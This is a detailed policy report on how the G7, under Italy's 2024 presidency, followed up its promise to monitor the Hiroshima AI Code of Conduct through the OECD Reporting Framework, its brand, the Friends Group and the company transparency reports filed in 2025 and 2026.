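# Italy's G7 presidency and the promise to monitor the Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct

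## The code of conduct and what G7 leaders promised at Apulia

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) is a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. G7 leaders welcomed it on 30 October 2023, during Japan's presidency. In June 2024, at a summit in Apulia in southern Italy, they backed work on a way to monitor how organisations apply it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then built the Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire that it opened in February 2025. What the leaders committed to at Apulia depends on a few verbs in one paragraph of their closing statement, and later official summaries overstate the commitment.

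### The G7, its presidency and the OECD

The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. It began in 1975 as a mainly economic forum, according to the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students at the University of Toronto that follows the summits. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. One member holds the presidency for a calendar year, hosts the leaders' summit, chairs the ministers' meetings and steers the agenda. Italy held the presidency in 2024, as Davies (2024) notes in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*, and Canada took over for 2025.

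The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that gathers data and drafts common standards for its member countries, which include all seven G7 states. Unlike the G7, it has a permanent secretariat, so it can continue work after a G7 presidency ends.

A communiqué is the statement that leaders adopt at a summit. Parliaments do not ratify it and courts cannot enforce it, but a government that ignores a commitment in it loses credibility. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which the Toronto researchers use to decide what counts as a summit promise, defines commitments as politically binding statements of intent and describes the members as autonomous and sovereign.

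### The 11 actions

The Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in May 2023. The G7 addressed it to developers of the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI and foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it. The grouping below largely follows the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED).

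| Subject | Actions | What organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1, 2 | Test systems for dangers before and after release, and reduce those dangers; watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use |
| Openness | 3, 4, 5 | Publish what systems can and cannot do; share information about incidents; disclose policies for governance and risk management |
| Security and provenance | 6, 7 | Protect models, servers and data from theft and insiders; help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks |
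| Research and public benefit | 8, 9 | Fund research on safety and social risks; direct AI towards problems such as climate, health and education |
| Standards | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and use them |
| Data | 11 | Manage the quality of training data; protect personal data and intellectual property |

The code's actions vary in detail. Under action 1, the G7 listed dangers that testing should cover, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Action 3 includes a transparency report for every significant new release, with the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Action 9, however, doesn't specify how much effort would be enough.

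The G7 called the Code "voluntary guidance". It asked organisations to act in proportion to the risks, let each jurisdiction decide how to implement the actions, and intended the Code to be followed while governments worked on more lasting rules. The text contains no penalties and no procedure for signing up. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes the Code as an international complement to the EU's AI Act, which would be binding law. The G7 Research Group judged the binding language of the Hiroshima documents relatively weak, and pointed out that the G7 recommended security controls without specifying them. Such loose wording affects monitoring. Many of the actions apply only "where appropriate" or "where technically feasible", so anyone checking an organisation's conduct would first have to decide what counts as doing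 the action.

### Where the idea of monitoring came from

The idea of monitoring predates both the Code and Italy's G7 presidency. On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital and technology ministers announced that they would write a code of conduct and listed ten possible principles for it, but did not mention monitoring. The idea was in the draft principles by 13 October, when the European Commission opened a one-week public survey on them. The Commission cited a commitment by G7 members to develop proposals for monitoring tools and asked respondents what the mechanism should look like, as a form completed by the consultancy EY (2023) shows. Monitoring therefore entered the public drafts within about five weeks of the ministers' announcement, though officials may well have discussed it in private earlier.

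The final Code has the same commitment. In its opening pages, the G7 wrote, "We also commit to develop proposals", in consultation with the OECD and others, for monitoring tools and mechanisms that would help organisations "stay accountable". The same sentence appears in the companion document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. It commits the G7 only to developing proposals. The next sentence is weaker still, describing effective monitoring mechanisms as something "which we may explore to develop".

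On 1 December 2023 the ministers set out a work plan for Italy's G7 presidency. They said they would develop a proposal for tools to monitor the Code, and they planned a website listing the organisations that commit to it.

Japan handed the work over to Italy in Rome on 22 January 2024. The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a research institute in the city, organised the afternoon event for the Italian prime minister's office. IAI's announcement, *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2024), presents it as the launch of a campaign to get organisations to adhere to the Code. The two-hour agenda included 75 minutes of statements by AI companies and other stakeholders, but no item on monitoring.

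The G7 took up the question of monitoring again in March 2024, when its industry and technology ministers met in Verona and Trento. Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister for enterprises, and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for digital policy, co-chaired the meeting. In their declaration of 15 March, the ministers looked forward to developing mechanisms to monitor how organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code apply it, with the OECD's support. They went further in an annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. One of its key actions is to "identify, develop, and introduce" monitoring tools, both to foster accountability and to understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness".

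That was more ambitious than the Code. The G7 had offered proposals in October 2023, but the ministers now had working tools in mind and wanted to use them to learn whether the Code made any difference. However, their wording was softer than before: they "welcome" the key actions and "plan to work together" on them.

The UK and Italian governments described the outcome differently on the day. According to the UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), a short official summary, the ministers agreed only "to explore the development of" monitoring mechanisms. The Italian G7 Presidency (2024) announced that it was itself committing to develop them with stakeholders. It also wrote of monitoring the Code's voluntary "adoption", where the ministers had written "application". The difference could matter because a list of names is enough to track adoption, while application concerns what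 the listed organisations do. In the Italian G7 Presidency's separate *Trento AI Declaration*, officials and companies used another term, "implementation framework".

### The wording at Apulia

The leaders met from 13 to 15 June 2024. Their communiqué is 36 pages long, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute that reported on the summit. Three sentences in the communiqué's AI section are about the Code.

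The G7 leaders first "welcome" their ministers' efforts to advance the Hiroshima outcomes, including the development of "a reporting framework for monitoring" the Code. They then "look forward to" a pilot of that framework, developed with the OECD, ahead of the ministers' meeting in October. Next they switch to the future tense, writing "We will work towards developing a brand" to identify organisations that voluntarily take part in the framework. Elsewhere in the section, they also welcome support from beyond the G7, as shown by the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that back the Hiroshima AI Process.

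Only the brand is phrased as something the leaders themselves would do. Under the Toronto manual, "will" marks a commitment, while "welcome" and "look forward to" do not. The preamble, where the leaders summarised their own results, supports this reading. Its line on AI lists two deliverables, an action plan on AI at work and the brand, and omits the framework, the pilot and monitoring. There the leaders say they will "develop" the brand, which is slightly stronger than "work towards".

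The promise could arguably be read more generously. The manual is a scholars' convention, and this version dates from two years after the summit. It instructs coders to weigh context, lets them join consecutive sentences that are tightly linked, and counts instructions to bodies in which G7 members have predominant influence, including the OECD. The leaders could also hardly work towards a label for organisations that take part in a reporting framework while abandoning the framework itself. These points seem strong enough to bring the framework within the promise. They give much less support for including monitoring, because an organisation could receive the label for taking part in the reporting without anyone checking its answers.

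Later official accounts describe a firmer commitment than the leaders wrote at Apulia in June 2024. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024), an announcement of 23 December, says the leaders "reaffirmed their commitment" to developing the framework. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a short history on its website, uses the same phrase, and the ISED toolkit also says the leaders reaffirmed the work. None of the three sentences from Apulia contains that phrase. It is defensible as a description of the whole process, since the G7 had used the word "commit" in October 2023, though only about proposals.

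No outside assessment has settled whether the G7 kept its promise to monitor the code of conduct. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) counted 469 commitments from the summit and assessed 20 of them. The AI commitment it assessed was about AI in the workplace.

### What a reader could hold the G7 to, and whom

The three sentences contain four things that someone could later ask for.

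The clearest promise is the framework, a finished set of questions, written with the OECD, that organisations can answer. The leaders called it "forthcoming" and gave no date for it. They gave a time only for the pilot, which they tied to the ministers' meeting due in October 2024, four months after the summit. The brand has no deadline, no owner and no criteria beyond taking part in and implementing the framework. It would identify organisations that report on the Code, whereas the public list that ministers had planned in December 2023 was to name those that commit to it.

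The leaders mentioned monitoring as the purpose of the framework, whereas the other three items are outputs. A framework can exist without achieving its purpose, so someone could confirm that all three outputs were delivered and still not know whether anybody was monitoring anything.

Italy and the G7 as a whole also had different responsibilities. As chair, Italy made a procedural promise to advance the work during 2024 and bring the other members along. According to the Italian summary in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the members made a request, their digital and technology working group acted on it under Italy's chairmanship, and the group called on the OECD to identify and develop mechanisms. Italy could call meetings, circulate drafts and press for a text by December, but its authority as chair ended with the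 year, and it could not oblige the United States or Japan to make their companies answer a questionnaire.

In both the Code and the communiqué, "we" means the whole G7. All the members share the 2023 commitment to produce proposals for monitoring. They also share the promise of a brand, which had no deadline and so passed to later presidencies. It would be unfair to blame Italy alone if the brand never appeared, and finishing the framework on time under Italy's chairmanship would not fulfil the other members' obligations.

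### Two meanings of monitoring

"Monitoring" can mean collecting organisations' descriptions of what they do, or checking what they do. On action 6, which covers security, a developer might write that it restricts access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In the first sense of monitoring, the OECD publishes that answer. In the second, someone independent of the developer tests the restrictions and can report that they fail.

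The Commission's survey of October 2023 offered four options on monitoring the code, and respondents could choose more than one: monitoring by an internationally trusted organisation, monitoring by national organisations, self-assessment, or no monitoring. The European Union wanted a mechanism that would publicly name companies that fell short, while the United States opposed oversight of companies' progress. EY argued for self-assessment as the base, with independent verification added for high-risk and frontier systems. It thought national authorities were the most likely to have the capacity for the work, with an international body perhaps coordinating them. EY sells assurance services and so has an interest in that answer, but its proposal does show that organisations can be free to join a code and still accept outside checks once they have joined.

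In the texts that led to Apulia, the G7 gave monitoring two aims without choosing between them. The first, stated in the Code, is to help organisations "stay accountable", which suits self-reporting. The second, which ministers added in March 2024, is to learn the Code's "impact and effectiveness". That is hard to do from self-descriptions alone, since an organisation may describe a practice it had before the Code existed, or one it follows badly. The Apulia phrase, a "reporting framework for monitoring", combines both ideas. "Reporting framework" suggests that organisations will describe themselves. The monitoring purpose could still be met if governments, researchers or journalists compared the published answers with other evidence, but the leaders did not assign anyone to do this.

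The OECD favoured self-description from the start. Its pilot questionnaire of July 2024, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), was a survey for organisations to complete "to the best of their ability". On its current page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD describes the framework as a way for organisations to "demonstrate their alignment" with the Code's actions. The pilot's stated objective, "to contribute to monitoring" the Code's voluntary application, was more careful than the leaders' phrase because it made the survey one input among others, which the OECD did not name.

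## Official records: how the framework was delivered, and Italy's place in the Friends Group

The G7 and the OECD took from July 2024 to February 2025 to turn the framework that G7 leaders had called "forthcoming" into a working website. Italy held the G7 presidency for every step except the launch.

### From draft to launch

The G7's digital and technology working group, under Italian chairmanship, oversaw the first draft with the OECD's support. When the OECD (2024) announced the pilot in July, it credited "leading AI developers across G7 countries" with helping. The Italian summary that the UK government published in October listed a wider group of contributors, including businesses, academics, civil society groups and research institutes. According to both accounts, the kind of company that would later fill in the questionnaire helped write it.

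Official texts give different start dates for the pilot. The Italian summary gives 9 July 2024, but the G7 ministers' joint statement, issued the same day as the summary, gives 19 July. The OECD's web page for the pilot also gives 19 July, so 9 July looks like a typo. All of them give 6 September as the closing date.

Twenty organisations in ten countries responded to the pilot. Five of the countries belong to the G7 (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other five are Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. No French or Italian organisation is on record as having tested the framework, although Italy chaired the work. The respondents included universities and consulting firms that work on AI compliance and auditing, as well as developers, according to the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting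 Framework* (2024), a report on the pilot that the Italian government prepared for publication.

G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid, which means outsiders cannot compare the answers with the OECD's account of them. The OECD reported that participants praised the draft's coverage and its fit with the Code, but it gave numbers only for the complaints. Fourteen of the 20 participants wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, 13 wanted freer formatting, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Six wanted a better fit with other voluntary pledges. Six complained that they did not know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive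 information.

The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, and the digital and technology ministers discussed them at Cernobbio on 15 October, so the pilot was complete in time for the meeting the leaders had tied it to. The ministers set a loose target, to "advance" the framework by the end of the year. They also looked forward to work on the brand "under the Italian Presidency", which was the closest the brand came to having a deadline.

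On 23 December, eight days before its term ended, the G7 Italian Presidency announced that the framework was final. It wrote that the Cernobbio ministers had "resolved to complete and advance" the text by the end of the year. The ministers' own wording was less firm, though Italy did complete the text by then. The presidency also promised an online form for early 2025 but did not mention the brand.

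The OECD launched version 1 of the framework on 7 February 2025, after the G7 presidency had passed from Italy to Canada. Thirteen companies, seven Japanese and six American, had already pledged to complete it. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April and accepted later ones at any time. In its *News & Updates* for the launch day, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described the framework as a mechanism for "checking and reporting the status of the application" of the Code, though the OECD's rules provide for reporting with very little checking.

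### How version 1 works

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 lettered questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Example of what an organisation has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Whether it uses independent outside experts to assess risks |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
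| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What research it pursues to reduce environmental risks from AI |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy or training schemes |

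Nearly all the answers are free text. One question reads, "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Another, part of a long item on security, reads, "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" A company could answer the second with just "yes", and the OECD would presumably count it as answered. The questionnaire has no question about how many incidents an organisation had in the past year, or what its tests found. In March 2024 the ministers had wanted to learn the Code's "impact and effectiveness", and a questionnaire about practices is poorly suited to that.

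The OECD grouped the questions by theme rather than by the Code's actions, and put the relevant action numbers in each section's heading. Action 4, on sharing information about incidents, appears in four sections, and action 10, on technical standards, appears in five. Anyone who wants to know how a company applies a single action has to piece the answer together from several sections.

The pilot complaints had a mixed effect. Two consecutive questions in the governance section still cover how an organisation shares information about incidents. The questionnaire also doesn't define "unreasonable risks". The OECD instead asks each organisation how it defines them, in an opening question almost unchanged from the draft. Asking has some merit, since a company's definition is worth knowing, but two companies can then report on quite different things under one heading. Some participants had wanted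 a choice of disclosure levels, including publication only as part of aggregate results, but the OECD publishes every company report in full, under the organisation's name.

Under the OECD rules, any organisation may file a report if its home jurisdiction is an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an international initiative on AI policy) or an adherent to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Filers must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. The launch announcement had softer wording on refiling, with organisations "welcome to update their reports annually".

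The OECD Secretariat, its permanent staff, checks that the submitting organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

Even so, the rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from the brand's web page if it files late, ignores a request for a further submission, or turns out to have acted in a way "not in line with its submission". The last ground makes sense only if someone compares the organisation's conduct with its answers. The Secretariat has ruled itself out, and the rules don't assign the job to anyone else or explain how an outsider could complain. The OECD can request supporting information that it does not publish, which would help in an inquiry. But an inquiry would probably begin only after a journalist, regulator or whistleblower had made a discrepancy public, and even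 then the OECD would not have to act.

### What became of the brand

The brand consists of a listing and a logo. An OECD web page lists the names, logos and reports of organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire. The brand's own logo, which the OECD explains on a page called *HAIP Brand*, combines a pink cherry blossom for Japan's 2023 presidency with an olive tree for Italy's in 2024, growing from roots drawn as a neural network. It is unclear whether the brand was developed during Italy's term, as the ministers had hoped, because neither Italy in December 2024 nor the OECD in February 2025 mentioned it when announcing the framework.

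The OECD warns in its disclaimer that a listing does not certify "compliance with the HAIP International Code of Conduct" or endorse an organisation's practices or AI systems.

This is consistent with Apulia, where the leaders wanted a brand to identify participants and did not ask for it to certify them. But people usually take a badge to mean that someone has inspected something, and the OECD encourages that reading when it writes that the brand "represents a global commitment to transparency, accountability, and trustworthy practices". The OECD's rules cover display of the brand on its own site, next to the reports and the disclaimer. They do not cover a company's use of the brand on a product or in a sales pitch, where a customer would see neither.

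### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD announced a pilot of a revised questionnaire in March 2026 and tested it with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers under France's presidency. The OECD (2026) said the new version was simpler, especially for small and medium-sized companies, and responded to feedback on the first round.

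The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, but these have more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so whether it is shorter depends on how one counts. The form of the answers has changed more. Version 1 had an open question about what practices an organisation uses to identify risks. Version 2.0 has a long list of checkboxes, from internal red-teaming to independent third-party testing, followed by space to explain in free text who has the authority to release a system and what evidence they need.

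Tick-boxes make company reports easier to compare, because a reader can count how many organisations use outside testers without interpreting 20 short essays. But they also show companies the expected answers, which encourages them to tick whatever sounds familiar and hides what they would have left out of their own descriptions. The free-text follow-ups reduce this problem but do not remove it.

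Filers now state whether they develop models, build applications on them, or deploy AI systems in their own work, and symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions to model developers, 30 to application developers and 22 to deployers. A hospital or bank that only uses AI could therefore skip nine questions, but a small company that builds an application could skip only one.

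Version 1 had no question about AI agents, systems that use tools and act with some autonomy to reach a goal. In Question 14 of version 2.0, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents and, if so, which controls they apply: limits on what the agent may do, human approval or interruption, monitoring, or logs of its actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which makes this one of the few places in the questionnaire where a company can plainly record that it lacks a safeguard.

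The OECD did not mention some of the rewording in its launch announcement. In the list of research topics, "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" now appear roughly where "bias and disinformation" and "fairness" used to be. The question in version 1 was about research an organisation was pursuing "to minimize socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI". The new question is about research on socio-economic or environmental "considerations", so a company could answer it by describing work on productivity. These edits are small, but anyone comparing reports from 2025 and 2026 will be comparing answers to different questions.

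The OECD did not change its approach to verification. On its page *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it repeated that the Secretariat would not assess the substance of reports, and it kept the disclaimer about the brand. But it made a more modest claim about monitoring. At the launch in February 2025 it had written that the initiative "monitors the application" of the Code; in May 2026 it wrote that the framework "contributes to monitoring" it. More than 50 organisations pledged to file under the new version, including the French developer Mistral AI, the transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be included in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September 2026.

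### The Friends Group and Italy's part in it

The G7 also needed support from non-member governments, and Japan organised it. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at a side event of an OECD ministerial meeting, six weeks before the Apulia summit. The group began with 49 countries and regions. In his speech, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Kishida called it "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of HAIP.

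By 29 October 2025 the group had grown to 57 countries and one region, the European Union, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The newest members then were Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt. By March 2026 it had 66 members.

Members first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, three weeks after the launch of version 1, and announced the Partners' Community there. Its 16 original members included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the OECD and the World Bank, and it had 38 members by March 2026. One of its main aims, according to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, is to get more companies and organisations to take part in the Reporting Framework.

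The second Tokyo meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, drew 34 of the 66 members, with Brazil as an observer. It produced the *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026*, a list of voluntary projects for members to carry out over the coming year. Only a few directly concern the Reporting Framework. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to lead workshops on it or on the OECD's AI principles, and Japan, Singapore and the Korean school are to study how HAIP fits with other governance schemes. Much of the rest is seminars, training courses and web pages about the partners' existing work. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set no target for the number of company reports and planned no review of their accuracy.

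Italy is a member of the Friends Group, listed as "Italian Republic" in October 2025. Membership does not seem to oblige it to do anything specific. The Japanese ministries define the group by its support for the "spirit" of HAIP, and their accounts include no duty to pay, to report, or to bring in domestic companies. Italy had already made more concrete commitments as a G7 member.

Little is on record about what Italy has done in the group. A Japanese-language briefing by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), reports that senior officials from about 40 countries and regions, "including the G7", attended the first Tokyo meeting, so Italy was presumably represented. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) shows that nine countries, not including Italy, took part in the second meeting at ministerial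 level. No Italian ministry, company or institute leads a project in the Action Plan.

Italy's absence from the plan may have little significance. Japan is the only G7 government listed in the plan as leading a project, although the UK's foreign office is to co-host a workshop with Thailand, Japan and the OECD. Research centres in Canada and France contribute through a network, and American companies lead many of the projects. Germany is also absent. The records also come from the host, which had more reason to record its own work than Italy's. Still, Italy's documented contribution to HAIP falls almost entirely within 2024, when it chaired the G7.

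### Whether anyone has scored the promise

The G7 Research Group's report on Apulia is an outside assessment of members' compliance, but none of the commitments it scored concerns the Code, the Reporting Framework or the brand. The group gives each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. Italy averaged +0.85, which the group converts to 93 percent.

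The report covers one AI commitment, which concerns the workplace. The G7 Research Group gave full marks on it to Italy and every other member except France, which got a 0. The 94 percent average for AI is therefore not evidence that the G7 kept its promise on the Code.

The researchers left out the framework, although the period they covered, 15 June 2024 to 15 May 2025, included the pilot, Italy's announcement and the launch. The framework would probably have scored well if they had assessed it, because their method gives credit for government actions and the G7 had produced a finished questionnaire within eight months of the summit.

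Such a score would have had the same limit as the official records, which cannot establish that the framework works because the officials who wrote them did not examine what developers do. The records are good evidence that the framework exists, since anyone can open the questionnaire, read the rules and look up the launch date.

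## Company reports: who filed and what they disclosed

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, dated 24 April 2025, announced the publication of the first 19 company reports. Another came in May and four more between mid-October and mid-November, bringing the total to 24. The 25th and last of the year, from the Indian IT services company Infosys, appeared on 29 December.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers the 24 reports available by late November. Nine of the filers were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Three of the seven G7 countries, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, had no filers in the first round.

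Of the 24 filers, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten, including a German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI. A Korean preparatory school also filed. Organisations far from the frontier of AI could evidently take part, so Italy's lack of a developer on the scale of OpenAI does not explain why no Italian organisation filed.

### Pledges and the Trento declaration

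All 13 companies that had pledged by the launch of version 1 later filed reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. On the OECD's list, seven of their reports are dated 15 April, the date the OECD had asked for, or earlier. Five are dated within the next eight days, and Amazon's is dated 31 October.

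The companies named on the Trento AI Declaration of March 2024 have a much poorer filing record. Five of the 16 were among the 24 filers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. None of the Italian companies in the group filed.

Nobody on the declaration had promised to answer the questionnaire, which opened almost a year later, so it would be harsh to call the other 11 defaulters. The 13 companies at the launch had promised to answer it, and some were probably well into drafting when the OECD announced their names. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations in the task force that informed the questionnaire's development, fewer than half went on to file a report.

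Still, the recruitment campaign that Italy launched in Rome had poor results. By 30 November 2026 the OECD's list had 60 reports from two years of filing, none of them from an Italian organisation.

### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, a working paper from September 2025, covers the first 20 reports. A shorter OECD companion piece, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, summarizes the results in ten findings.

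Many organisations reported red-teaming and using AI tools to test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks and described more advanced evaluations. Common security practices included penetration testing, encryption and real-time monitoring.

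Companies that serve consumers published model or system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly put this information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Companies commonly engaged with academics and governments, and less commonly with civil society. The weakest area was content provenance, the subject of action 7. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but adoption of watermarks and cryptographic signatures remained limited, and mainly the larger firms were piloting them.

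The findings are a helpful guide to what companies chose to mention. But the ten-point summary gives no counts, so "many" could mean eight organisations or 18. Several findings also describe trends, such as growing investment in safety research, which a single round of reports cannot establish without relying on the companies' own claims. In the press release, the OECD (2025) went further and relied on developers' own statements to announce that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure.

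The OECD later overstated the paper's coverage too. In *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post of 23 November 2026, its staff wrote that the paper had analysed all 25 reports from 2025, but five of those came out after the paper.

### How outside readers found the reports

Bogen and colleagues were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 pages or fewer. Length was a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

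Filers also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a specific model. Eight wrote as developers and six as deployers, with the rest somewhere in between. A hospital comparing how two suppliers test for dangerous failures might find that one describes a policy covering hundreds of products and the other describes tests on one model. Even if both answers were accurate, the hospital would learn little about which product is safer.

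The reports varied by type of company. Telecoms operators and IT services firms tended to manage AI through their existing risk processes, including ethics committees and legal reviews, and said little about the risks of frontier models. Small developers often described their testing in detail but said less about governance, and some included promotional material. Foundation model developers relied heavily on documents they had published elsewhere and were vague about how those policies work in practice. Bogen and colleagues call this a paradox, since the companies with the most capacity to answer, and under the most scrutiny, may give less detail than others.

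Two omissions make the reports less useful for monitoring. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge them. Most also did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting, so a reader cannot tell whether a company applies the Code or intends to.

The questionnaire partly explains the lack of detail, as Bogen and colleagues acknowledge. Many questions in version 1 took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies gave similarly general answers. When asked about privacy, they tended to reply that they had privacy policies and said little about how they keep personal details out of training data or stop a model from repeating them.

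### One question, two answers

The first question in version 1 was how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, answered it very differently.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long. It answers one question with a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. Most of its other answers take the same form. One such sentence covers five sub-questions on security, including whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A simple "yes" to that question would have been more informative. But Anthropic answered a few questions directly, stating, for example, that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards.

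Anthropic's report is short, but the pages it links to may contain more detail than another company's answers. Anthropic can edit those pages, so they may no longer show what it was telling the public in April 2025. Many of the answers point to its *Voluntary commitments* page, which now refers to compliance with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that the state adopted months after Anthropic filed.

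Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 60 pages long, and its reply to the same question is several hundred words. The reply opens with preamble about the company's commitment to transparency, including one paragraph that appears twice in a row. Microsoft then explains that it tracks three high-risk capabilities in its most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. It may release a model that it rates low or medium risk on these, with appropriate safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and mitigation first. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

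It also sorts uses of AI into categories. One is "sensitive uses", which could seriously affect people's life opportunities, safety or rights. A team working on a sensitive use must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft's answer is more useful to readers because it sets out rules that they could later compare with the company's conduct. But Microsoft did not define "unreasonable risks", a term used in the question, or say how it had rated any model or whether it had ever paused one.

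Microsoft says it measures risk automatically. One AI model plays a hostile user, the system under test responds, and another model grades the exchange. The company checks those grades against human ones but does not report how accurate they are. In its answer on testing, the only figures it gives for its red-teaming software measure popularity: more than 2,000 stars and more than 200 copies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

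### The 2026 round

The OECD received 31 reports under version 2.0 between June and September 2026 and published them together on 2 October. Four more appeared in November, from France, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
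| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |

France went from no reports to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency, which suggests that a host government can recruit filers. The pattern is weak, since both Canadian reports in 2025, when Canada held the presidency, came from the TELUS group. The questionnaire was not yet open during Italy's term, but Italy has had almost two years since then to recruit filers.

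Pledges have been a less reliable guide to who files this time. By the end of November, about 20 of the more than 50 organisations on the OECD's May pledge list had filed. Roughly 14 organisations that had not pledged also filed, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi. More may file, as the OECD is now accepting reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027.

Only 16 of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, apparently including Google, filed again in 2026. By 30 November, the other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had all passed version 1's 12-month limit for filing a new report. Those that filed in April 2025 had some excuse for missing the limit, because the OECD was still preparing version 2.0 in April 2026.

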